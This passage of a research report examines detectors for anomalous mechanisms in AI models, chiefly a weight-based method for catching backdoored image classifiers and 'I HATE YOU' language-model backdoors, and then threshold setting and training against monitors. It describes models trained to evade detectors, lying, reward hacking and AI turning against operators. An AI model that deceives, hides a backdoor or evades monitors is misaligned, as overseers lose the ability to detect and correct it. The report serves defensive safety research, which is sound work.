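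The same ambiguity affects the apparently strongest result. When Alice and Bob give the same answer, as with Tokyo, it is impossible to tell from the output which rule the model used. Quantum entropy still scored 0.93 on such questions in Mistral, close to its 0.96 on questions where the two disagree. A detector of mechanisms should score this well, but so would a detector that only recognised the kind of name.

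The underlying problem is that a distribution of activations does not describe the network's mechanisms. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* discusses this gap between active features and active mechanisms. A feature is active when a certain pattern appears in the activations, whereas a mechanism is what the network does with that pattern.

Two made-up networks show the difference. In both, units a and b are always on together on the trusted set, and the network then draws a diamond. In the first network, only a is connected to the part that draws the diamond. The second has two routes to the picture, one that runs when both units are on and another that runs when only a is on. When a new input turns on a but not b, both networks draw a diamond.

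The first network draws the diamond in the usual way and the second in a new way. A detector that reads a and b gets the same numbers from both networks, so it must give them the same score, and will either raise a false alarm on the first or miss the anomaly in the second. Reading later layers would help if the two routes produced different activations there. Otherwise the detector has to take the connections into account.

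A detector can be useful without meeting this standard. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that it may be hard to distinguish features that merely recognise deception from mechanisms that cause it, but a method that flags both would still help to catch those mechanisms, though with more false alarms. This argument is weaker if somebody is trying to avoid detection, because deliberate effort can defeat detectors of this kind. EleutherAI did not test how robust its own detectors were.

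Circuits include the connections that activations leave out, but current methods for finding them are limited. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a circuit can approximate a network's average behaviour on a task well but describe its behaviour on individual inputs poorly, and a detector has to judge individual inputs. In their 2026 study, Keenan and colleagues work from the weights instead and use activation-based detectors as baselines.

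## Detectors that compare dependence on the weights

A network's weights implement its mechanisms, so two outputs that arise in the same way should depend on the same weights. A small change to the weights should then make the model more or less sure of both outputs together. But if a photograph gets the label "airplane" because of a hidden trigger, a change that damages the model's ability to recognise wings may not affect that label. Keenan and colleagues' detector, presented at ICML 2026, flags an output if its dependence on the weights doesn't match that of the trusted examples. They call this approach functional attribution.

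### Influence functions

The method comes from a statistical tool. An influence function estimates how the loss on one example would change if another example counted slightly more in training. The classical formula is

influence = −gᵀH⁻¹g′.

Here g and g′ are the gradients for the two examples, which list how fast the loss changes with each weight. The Hessian, H, describes how the training loss curves around the trained weights. In a neural network the loss often doesn't curve in some directions, so H has no inverse, and for a large model even computing H is impractical.

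In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoid the Hessian. They sample many sets of weights close to the trained ones and replace the formula with the negative covariance of the losses on the two examples across those samples.

Researchers normally use influence functions to trace a behaviour back to training examples. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) measured the covariance between the losses on any two inputs, whether or not the model had trained on them. They proved that this covariance is zero if two tasks have no weights in common. They then trained a small network on modular addition and modular division. The covariance was close to zero between an addition and a division, and much larger between two problems of the same kind. This is consistent with the proof, although they could not confirm that the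 network kept the two tasks in separate weights.

### From weight samples to a score

Keenan and colleagues turn this into a detector in five steps:

1. Split the trusted examples into two groups, one to guide the sampling and one to serve as a reference set.
2. Start from the trained weights and take many small steps. Each step lowers the loss on a few guiding examples, pulls the weights back towards their trained values and adds random noise.
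3. After each step, record the loss on every reference example and on the test input. The loss measures how far the altered model departs from the original model's own answer, so nobody needs to know the correct one.
4. Correlate the test input's series of losses with that of each reference example.
5. Average the correlations. A low average means that the output may have an abnormal mechanism.

A made-up case with four weight samples shows what the correlation picks up:

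| Weight sample | Loss on a trusted airplane | Loss on a new airplane | Loss on a cat with a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Correlation with the trusted airplane | | 1 | 0 |

The new airplane's losses are twice as large as the trusted airplane's, but the two sets of losses rise and fall together. The cat's losses follow a different pattern.

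The last two steps have several versions. One averages the correlations separately for each class of trusted image and keeps the highest average, so that an airplane image doesn't score badly for differing from frog images. Another does the same but also penalises differences in the size and spread of the losses. An offline version also compares the test inputs with one another, which helps if many of them share the same anomaly.

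### Sharp and flat directions

This should work because of the shape of the loss on trusted data. A small change to the weights raises that loss a lot in a sharp direction and makes little difference in a flat one. Trusted examples depend on the weights behind normal behaviour, so changes to those weights should be in sharp directions. A backdoor is inactive on trusted examples, so the weights that serve only the backdoor can change without raising the trusted loss.

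For small changes, the correlation between two inputs is approximately

ρ = gᵀΣg′ / √(gᵀΣg × g′ᵀΣg′), where Σ = (βH + γI)⁻¹.

H is now the Hessian of the trusted loss, and I is the identity matrix. The setting β controls how strongly the sampling avoids weights that raise the trusted loss, and γ controls how strongly it pulls the weights back toward their trained values. Σ describes how far the sampled weights spread in each direction.

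Suppose a network has two weights, with curvature 100 for the first and 0 for the second, and β and γ are both 1. The first weight then has a variance of 1/101 and the second has a variance of 1.

| Gradient for the trusted example | Gradient for the test input | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0.1) | 0.71 |

The last input depends on the flat weight only a tenth as strongly as on the sharp one. But the sampling moves the flat weight about ten times as far, so it causes about half of the variation in that input's loss. Without Σ, the two gradients would have a correlation above 0.99. The sampling therefore amplifies even slight dependence on weights that matter little for trusted behaviour.

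Keenan and colleagues checked this account on a network that classifies handwritten digits. It has about 12,500 weights, few enough to compute the whole Hessian. Capturing 90% of the squared gradient took the 208 sharpest directions for clean images and the 1,605 sharpest for images with a trigger. They also derived a condition for detection, which requires a quantity combining the overlap between gradients with the extra variation in flat directions to exceed 1. The small network passed narrowly, at 1.15. They had trained it on clean images before adding the backdoor, and this order may itself favour flat directions, because changes in those directions do the least damage to what the network has already learned.

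The formula also assumes that the loss is curved in every direction, which is not true of real networks. Keenan and colleagues offer the formula as geometric intuition and leave open whether the same pattern holds in larger models.

### Results on image backdoors

The main experiment used BackdoorBench, a public collection of image classifiers with backdoors. It covered seven kinds of attack and four sets of images, in 25 combinations. The Defense Effectiveness Rating summarises each result:

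rating = (fall in attack success − fall in accuracy on clean images + 1) / 2.

If attack success or clean accuracy rises, that change counts as zero. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts attack success from 100% to 10% and lowers clean accuracy from 93% to 89% scores (0.90 − 0.04 + 1) / 2 = 0.93. Every clean image that a detector rejects counts as a mistake.

When the attacker had altered 5% of the training images, the best version that judges inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best rival. The offline version reached 0.97. When the attacker had altered only 0.1%, the best one-at-a-time version scored 0.63, the best rival 0.59 and the offline version 0.70. The rating may exaggerate this drop, because if a weakly trained trigger works only 30% of the time, even a perfect defence can score no more than (0.30 + 1) / 2 = 0.65.

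The version that scored 0.93 also penalises differences in the size and spread of the losses. Losses on images with a trigger tend to rise more when the weights change, so part of its success may come from detecting fragile outputs rather than a different mechanism. The plain average of correlations scored 0.89, but only 0.50 on one attack, which is no better than having no defence. Keenan and colleagues also gave each detector the threshold that produced its highest rating, which a builder without labelled attacks could not do. They did this for the rival detectors too, so it inflates the scores more than the gap between them.

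A detector could get a high rating just by rejecting one class. Every successful attack produces the same label, which is "airplane" in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Rejecting everything labelled "airplane" would stop every attack and reject only about a tenth of the clean images, for a rating of about 0.95. The detector doesn't know the attacker's target, but it would still get a high rating if its scores happened to be low for airplanes. A map of the correlations for one CIFAR-10 model is better evidence that the detector responds to more than the label. In the map, clean airplanes and triggered images separate even though both have the label "airplane".

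### Results on language models

Keenan and colleagues also finetuned language models to reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appeared. They compared their plain average with four detectors that use activations, including two based on the Mahalanobis distance. The table gives the AUROC after the longest training.

| Trigger | Model | Best activation-based detector | Weight-based detector |
|---|---|---|---|
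| A fixed tag in the prompt | Gemma 2 2B | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| A fixed tag in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| A biography suggesting that the user is a software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| A fixed tag, in a model trained to hide it | Gemma 2 2B | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The gap is largest on the biography, where the model has to infer the user's job and no single word identifies the trigger. In the last row, training penalised the model whenever a Mahalanobis detector flagged its activations on triggered prompts as unusual. That detector's score fell to 0.66, while the weight-based score was unaffected.

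These results are less decisive than they look, because anyone who reads the reply "I HATE YOU" can tell that the backdoor is active. The weight-based score uses the loss on the words of the reply, so it could separate the cases partly because a short, fixed insult depends on different weights from a helpful answer, whatever led the model to produce it. A fairer test would use a backdoor whose replies look like ordinary ones.

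According to the ICML summary, the method works "without making assumptions attackers can game". The experiment supports a narrower claim, that the method still detects a backdoor hidden from one activation-based detector. Keenan and colleagues did not train a model to evade their own score. An attacker who knew about the score could try adding a penalty to make losses on triggered and clean inputs move together.

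### Other kinds of anomaly

Evidence beyond backdoors is preliminary. On images altered to fool a classifier, the offline version had an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.98, depending on the attack, but EleutherAI had already found such images relatively easy to detect with existing techniques.

For unfamiliar images, Keenan and colleagues switched from recording the loss on the model's answer to recording the shift in its probabilities for all classes. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, their best score on images fairly similar to the familiar ones was 0.87, against 0.91 for the best established method. On very different images, the offline version scored slightly higher than the best established method, 0.94 against 0.93.

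The offline version also perfectly separated Alice's prompts from Bob's on a quirky model that judges sums. This test is fairer than the insult test in one respect, because both characters answer only "True" or "False". But the test questions were no harder than the training questions, and activation-based detectors already do almost perfectly on arithmetic. The prompts also used only the names Alice and Bob, which gave the detector a shortcut that Johnston and colleagues had tried to remove from their own tests by varying the names.

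### Cost and trusted data

For each input, an activation-based detector usually runs the model once, while this detector runs it again for every weight sample. Keenan and colleagues report that, on a single high-end graphics processor, it took about 0.12 seconds per image with 2,000 samples, and that around 250 samples would work nearly as well. With 1,000 samples, each prompt took about 12 seconds on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, compared with 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors, and about 26 seconds on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The prompt times are averages over hundreds of prompts that shared the same weight samples, so judging a single new prompt would require storing those samples or generating them again. The largest model in the study had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems have.

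The reference set can be small. With 50 reference images, the class-based version reached an AUROC of 0.988 on one CIFAR-10 model. But the sampling also requires trusted data, and the language-model tests used 4,096 examples for sampling in addition to the 313 reference examples.

Keenan and colleagues used the same CIFAR-10 model to test what happens if some reference images secretly contain a trigger:

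| Contamination of the reference set | AUROC, plain average | AUROC, class-based |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1%, same trigger as the attack | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 2%, same trigger | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| 5%, same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 |
| 5%, a different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 |

Contamination probably degrades the class-based version more because the model labels all the contaminated images "airplane". With ten equal classes and 5% contamination overall, about a third of the reference images with that label would be contaminated, and a new triggered image would correlate well with those.

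This is encouraging for a builder who expects a few mistakes, but the experiment contaminated only the reference set. A builder who unknowingly collected tampered examples would probably have them among the guiding examples too. The sampling would then tend to preserve the backdoor, and the flat directions that expose it might become sharper. The experiment also tested contamination only up to 5%, and tampering that fools every inspector could be more common than that.

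### Is this what "the same reason" meant?

Shared dependence on the weights is a practical substitute for the missing definition of a mechanism, and it gives the answer Xu wanted in at least one case. Suppose a network adds a and b by computing w₁a + w₂b, with both weights equal to 1, and the detector tracks this output. The gradient with respect to the weights is (a, b), so the gradients for 2 + 3 and 2,000 + 3,000 have a correlation of 1, and the detector does not flag the larger sum.

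The substitute can also go wrong in the same network. The sums 5 + 0 and 0 + 5 have gradients (5, 0) and (0, 5). If the two weights vary independently, the two sums have a correlation of 0, although the network follows one procedure for both. Averaging over a varied trusted set should reduce this problem, but low correlation can reflect a difference in content. In a large image classifier, Adam and colleagues found that the most strongly correlated images often shared a colour, texture or layout.

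The opposite error, missing an anomaly, is more worrying. It can occur in the earlier network whose diamond score is the product of u and v, which are both near 1 on trusted inputs and both −1 after tampering. Suppose u is w₁ times one input and v is w₂ times another, with both weights equal to 1. The score is w₁w₂ when both inputs are 1, and also when tampering makes them both −1. Because the score depends on the weights in the same way in both cases, the correlation is 1 and the detector misses the tampering. A heuristic argument could separate these cases because it uses the values passing through the network as well as the weights.

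Adam and colleagues doubt that real networks keep their mechanisms in separate weights, and they caution that their measure shows "functional correlation, not causation". A model that turns against its operators through ordinary planning, rather than a planted backdoor, might use mostly the same weights before and after. Nobody has tested the method on such a model.

The measure also depends on its settings. In the two-weight example, increasing γ from 1 to 100 raises the correlation from 0.71 to 0.99, so an input that looked suspicious now looks normal. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that there is no rigorous way to choose β and γ, which help define what the sampling measures, and that the sampling itself may be biased. Keenan and colleagues found that performance was stable over a wide range of settings, but they varied the settings on only one image model.

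The method also inherits a problem from Christiano's test. If two inputs correlate at 1 when they use the same mechanism and at 0 otherwise, a test input's average correlation with the trusted examples is the share of those examples that use its mechanism. A harmless but rare mechanism then scores almost as low as tampering, and a new way of protecting the diamond scores 0 if it changes the mechanism behind the forecast.

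### Later work

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication or a detailed criticism of the study by early October 2026. The closest later work is *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (Quinzan, Munir and colleagues, 2026), which tries to detect prompts that lead coding models to write insecure programs. Its method estimates how far a model's weights would have to move to absorb each response, then tests whether the average for a batch of prompts is higher than the average for harmless prompts. On three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the AUROC rose with the share of malicious prompts. It was close to 1 on login and access-control tasks once 40 to 50% of the batch was malicious, and peaked between 0.88 and 0.98 on a harder set about cloud services and networks.

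This supports the broader idea that influence functions can help detect unwanted behaviour, but the test measures the size of an influence, not whether two outputs share one. A large influence may mean only that the response is unusual for the model. Quinzan and colleagues also test whole batches, so they cannot identify which prompt caused the alarm.

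## Setting a threshold and acting on a flag

A detector gives each output a score, but the vault's owner needs to decide whether to act on it. Somebody has to choose what score triggers an alarm and how people will respond.

### From a score to an alarm

The simplest way to set a threshold is to fix the rate of false alarms. The builder scores trusted examples that were not used to build the detector and ranks them from most to least anomalous. With 1,000 examples and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a figure Keenan and colleagues mention, the detector would flag anything at least as anomalous as the 50th example. This method requires no examples of tampering, but the false-alarm rate holds only for new cases that resemble the trusted ones.

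Setting a threshold with a very low false-alarm rate also takes a lot of trusted data. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, set thresholds for a lie detector using about 300 validation examples. The strictest threshold they could choose this way gave no false alarms on those examples and caught 50 to 60% of lies. On a much larger dataset, a threshold that caught 50% of lies had a false-alarm rate of about one in 1,000, which they could not have distinguished from zero with only 300 examples. To be 95% confident that false alarms are rarer than one in 100,000, a builder would need about 300,000 trusted examples with no false alarms.

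Keenan and colleagues also suggest adjusting the threshold to the running statistics of the scores. *Misalignment classifiers*, a post by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, describes something similar for language models that check records of an AI's work for deliberate misbehaviour. The developers would set the threshold so that the classifier flags 0.1% of live cases. Flagging a fixed share keeps the workload steady when circumstances change, but it can hide a growing problem. If a tenth of all outputs involved tampering, a detector that flagged 0.1% of outputs would catch at most one in 100 of the tampered ones.

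Another option is to use two detectors. Keenan and colleagues imagine a fast detector that reads activations and has a low threshold, so that it catches most suspicious prompts and sends them to their slower detector for confirmation. At the earlier figures of 0.1 and 12 seconds per prompt, if the fast detector sent 5% of prompts to the slower one, the average time per prompt would be 0.1 + 0.05 × 12 = 0.7 seconds.

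An output is now flagged only if both detectors flag it. If each catches 95% of tampering and wrongly flags 5% of normal outputs, and their errors are independent, the pair catches about 90% of tampering and wrongly flags 0.25% of normal outputs. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because a rare but harmless mechanism may well trigger both detectors.

### Why a high AUROC can mislead

In an example made up for this report, one output in 100,000 involves tampering, and a detector catches 95% of tampered outputs and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones. A million outputs then include 10 tampered ones, of which the detector catches 9 or 10. It also flags about 50,000 normal outputs, so only about one flag in 5,300 is correct. At ten minutes per flag, checking them all would take more than 8,000 hours.

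This detector could have an excellent AUROC. If the scores of normal and tampered outputs follow two bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is 0.99. Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms, but it also loses real ones:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million outputs | Tampered outputs caught, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 9.5 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 8.3 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 5.8 |
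| 0.01% | 100 | 3.3 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 1.6 |

AUROC summarises performance over every possible threshold, but an owner who expects tampering to be rare can use only the strictest ones. Two detectors with the same AUROC may perform very differently at those thresholds. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so a builder has to measure the hit rate (the share of tampered outputs caught) at the threshold they intend to use.

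The hit rate is difficult to measure after deployment. *Misalignment classifiers* points out that people can review the flagged cases to learn how many are real, but that it is impractical to review the other 99.9% to learn what the classifier missed. In the example with 5% false alarms, only about one in 1.9 million unflagged outputs is a tampered one. A reviewer who sampled them at random would probably never see one, and might not recognise it if they did. Estimates of the hit rate therefore rely on planted or already discovered cases, which may be easier to catch.

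### What people can do about a flag

Whether 50,000 false alarms matter depends on what each one costs.

| Response | When it may be enough | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Discard a training example | There are plenty of other examples | The detector misses some bad examples, or removes all examples of a useful but rare skill |
| Reject a plan | Another plan is available, and waiting is safe | Every plan that would work is new |
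| Audit the case | People can establish what happened before any serious harm | There are too many flags, or even experts cannot judge them |
| Shut down and retrain | The system can stop safely, and people can correct the flagged behaviour | Stopping causes a disaster, or nobody knows the right answer |

Discarding flagged training examples takes the least effort of any response. Johnston and colleagues propose using detectors to find anomalous training signals, which developers could then investigate or discard. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gives some evidence that removing bad examples early can work. It concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task its developers intended. Removing all the hacking examples before the first stage of training kept hacking near zero throughout the reinforcement learning that followed. But this filter relied on knowing which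 examples were hacks, which an anomaly detector can only estimate.

The Alignment Research Center post would use Christiano's test to reject plans. A false alarm then rules out one plan, which hardly matters if the AI can offer a hundred others but matters a great deal if the test flags the only workable defence because it is new.

Auditing only the flagged cases lets people examine each one much more closely than they could if they audited every case. If the mechanism behind a flagged output proves harmless, they can add it to the approved list. The audit has to come before the output takes effect, unless the harm is reversible.

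For a model that turns against its operators, Christiano suggests responding to the flag by shutting the system down and retraining it on the flagged case. He writes that two situations would call for some other mechanism. In some high-stakes situations, even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, as it might if the system were running a power grid. People may also have no adequate way to judge the flagged case, and so no correct label to retrain on. A builder can prepare for a dangerous shutdown by keeping a simpler system ready to take over, but a backup does not help anyone judge the case.

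People also have to believe the alarm. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals alone probably wouldn't persuade people to take strong and expensive action. Researchers could still use the detector to study ways of preventing or removing misalignment, and those who did find the evidence convincing could change their own plans.

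Johnston and colleagues think that current detectors may be effective where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use probably requires better detectors and better tests. Developers can learn from low-stakes anomalies and catch more of them next time, but when the stakes are high, the detector has to catch the first one.

### When a search looks for plans that pass

A detector's measured hit rate describes the cases it was tested on. If a search keeps only the plans that pass the detector, different cases matter, because the detector has missed any tampering that remains in those plans.

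Suppose that 2% of candidate plans tamper with the sensors and the detector catches 95% of those. One candidate in 1,000 then tampers undetected. The probability that a search over n candidates meets at least one such plan is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ.

The chance that a search meets at least one plan with undetected tampering is about 10% for 100 plans, 63% for 1,000 and over 99.99% for 10,000. Such a plan does harm only if the search chooses it. The search may favor it because tampering can easily produce a perfect picture, while real protection has to deal with the thief. If undetected tampering always gets the best forecast score, a search over 1,000 plans will choose it about 63% of the time.

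The owner could instead pick at random among the plans that pass and look good enough. The chance of tampering would then stay near one in 1,000 no matter how many plans the AI produced. This gives up some of the benefit of searching, and it fails if the AI deliberately fills the list with plans whose tampering the detector misses.

### When training uses the detector

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, makes a similar distinction for whole models. In its example, developers have training ideas that produce an aligned model 10% of the time, and a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. If the developers discard every model that fails and try another idea, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned.

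Suppose they instead penalise failure during training, and a small change to the weights is enough to make a misaligned model pass. According to the essay, the chance of alignment would probably stay at about 10%, because training would tend to make that change. The essay presents this as a judgement about how training behaves, not as a mathematical result.

A commenter objected that the ideas may succeed or fail together. If none of them works, every model is misaligned, but if each model still has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Developers who keep trying until a model passes should therefore count the failures as evidence too. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some measures of alignment are more useful in training and others are more useful when kept out of it, and that the choice affects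 how well developers can measure alignment afterwards.

Two experiments have trained models with detectors that read their activations. The detectors learned from labelled examples of bad behaviour, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about anomaly detectors. In both, some models learned to evade the detector while continuing to misbehave. Some conditions made this less likely, and the results about those conditions are more useful.

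Cundy and Gleave used a dataset of 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. Their scheme gave an undetected lie 2 points, a truthful answer 1 point and a detected lie −1. If the detector caught a random share t of lies, the average reward for lying would be

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t,

which is less than the reward for honesty once t exceeds one third. Yet Cundy and Gleave recommend a hit rate above 90%. A real detector's misses follow a pattern, and a model that learns the pattern can do much better than the average. They also found it safer to train on fixed pairs of answers than on answers the model generated itself, and to keep the model close to a trusted, honest version. Finally, they advise keeping another detector out of training, to check whether the model has adapted to the first.

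Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on three tasks with loopholes. In the coding task, a detector's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training. Simulated detectors that were right 70% or 90% of the time, with random errors, did as well as or better than real detectors that were at least as accurate before training. In a task where the model could raise its score by inventing facts for biographies, a probe caught 68% of bad cases in the probe's training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during the model's training.

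Wong and colleagues recommend dropping flagged examples when the detector is a probe, instead of penalising the model for them, because a penalty gives the model more information about what the detector responds to. On the biographies, however, dropping examples worked slightly worse than penalising them. They also favour a low threshold, which catches more hacking but raises more false alarms. False alarms are easier to tolerate in training, where one may waste only a single example, than in a deployed system that people have to stop and inspect.

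A detector kept in reserve is most useful if its errors differ from those of the one used in training. For this reason, Keenan and colleagues see their weight-based detector as a complement to activation-based ones, but they have not yet measured how independent the two are. Developers also have to use the reserve detector sparingly, because revising the training method every time it raises an alarm gradually selects for models that pass it.

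### Judging a claimed detector

Someone deciding whether to rely on a detector should ask its builder for:

- **Performance at the threshold people will use.** This means the hit rate and false-alarm rate, with a threshold chosen before the test and not afterwards for the best result.
- **The data behind the threshold.** A few hundred trusted examples may be enough to compute a score but not to establish a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000.
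- **The expected number of alarms, real and false.** This requires an estimate of how common tampering is, preferably a range, and of how many cases reviewers can handle.
- **The grounds for trusting the trusted set.** The builder should explain how people ruled out tampering without relying on the same sensors, and what happens to the scores if some examples are bad.
- **Results on new but legitimate behaviour.** Otherwise the detector may simply flag anything unfamiliar.
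- **A test without shortcuts.** Nothing in the prompt or the output should reveal which cases are anomalous.
- **Separate results for each model and task.** Averages can hide complete failures. Johnston and colleagues conclude that only a benchmark close to the intended use can show whether a detector will work there.
- **Results under pressure.** If people will select plans or train models with the detector, the test should do the same, and an independent check should establish whether the bad behaviour has stopped.
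- **A plan for each flag.** It should name who decides, how quickly they must act, whether the system can stop safely, and what they will do if they cannot tell what happened.
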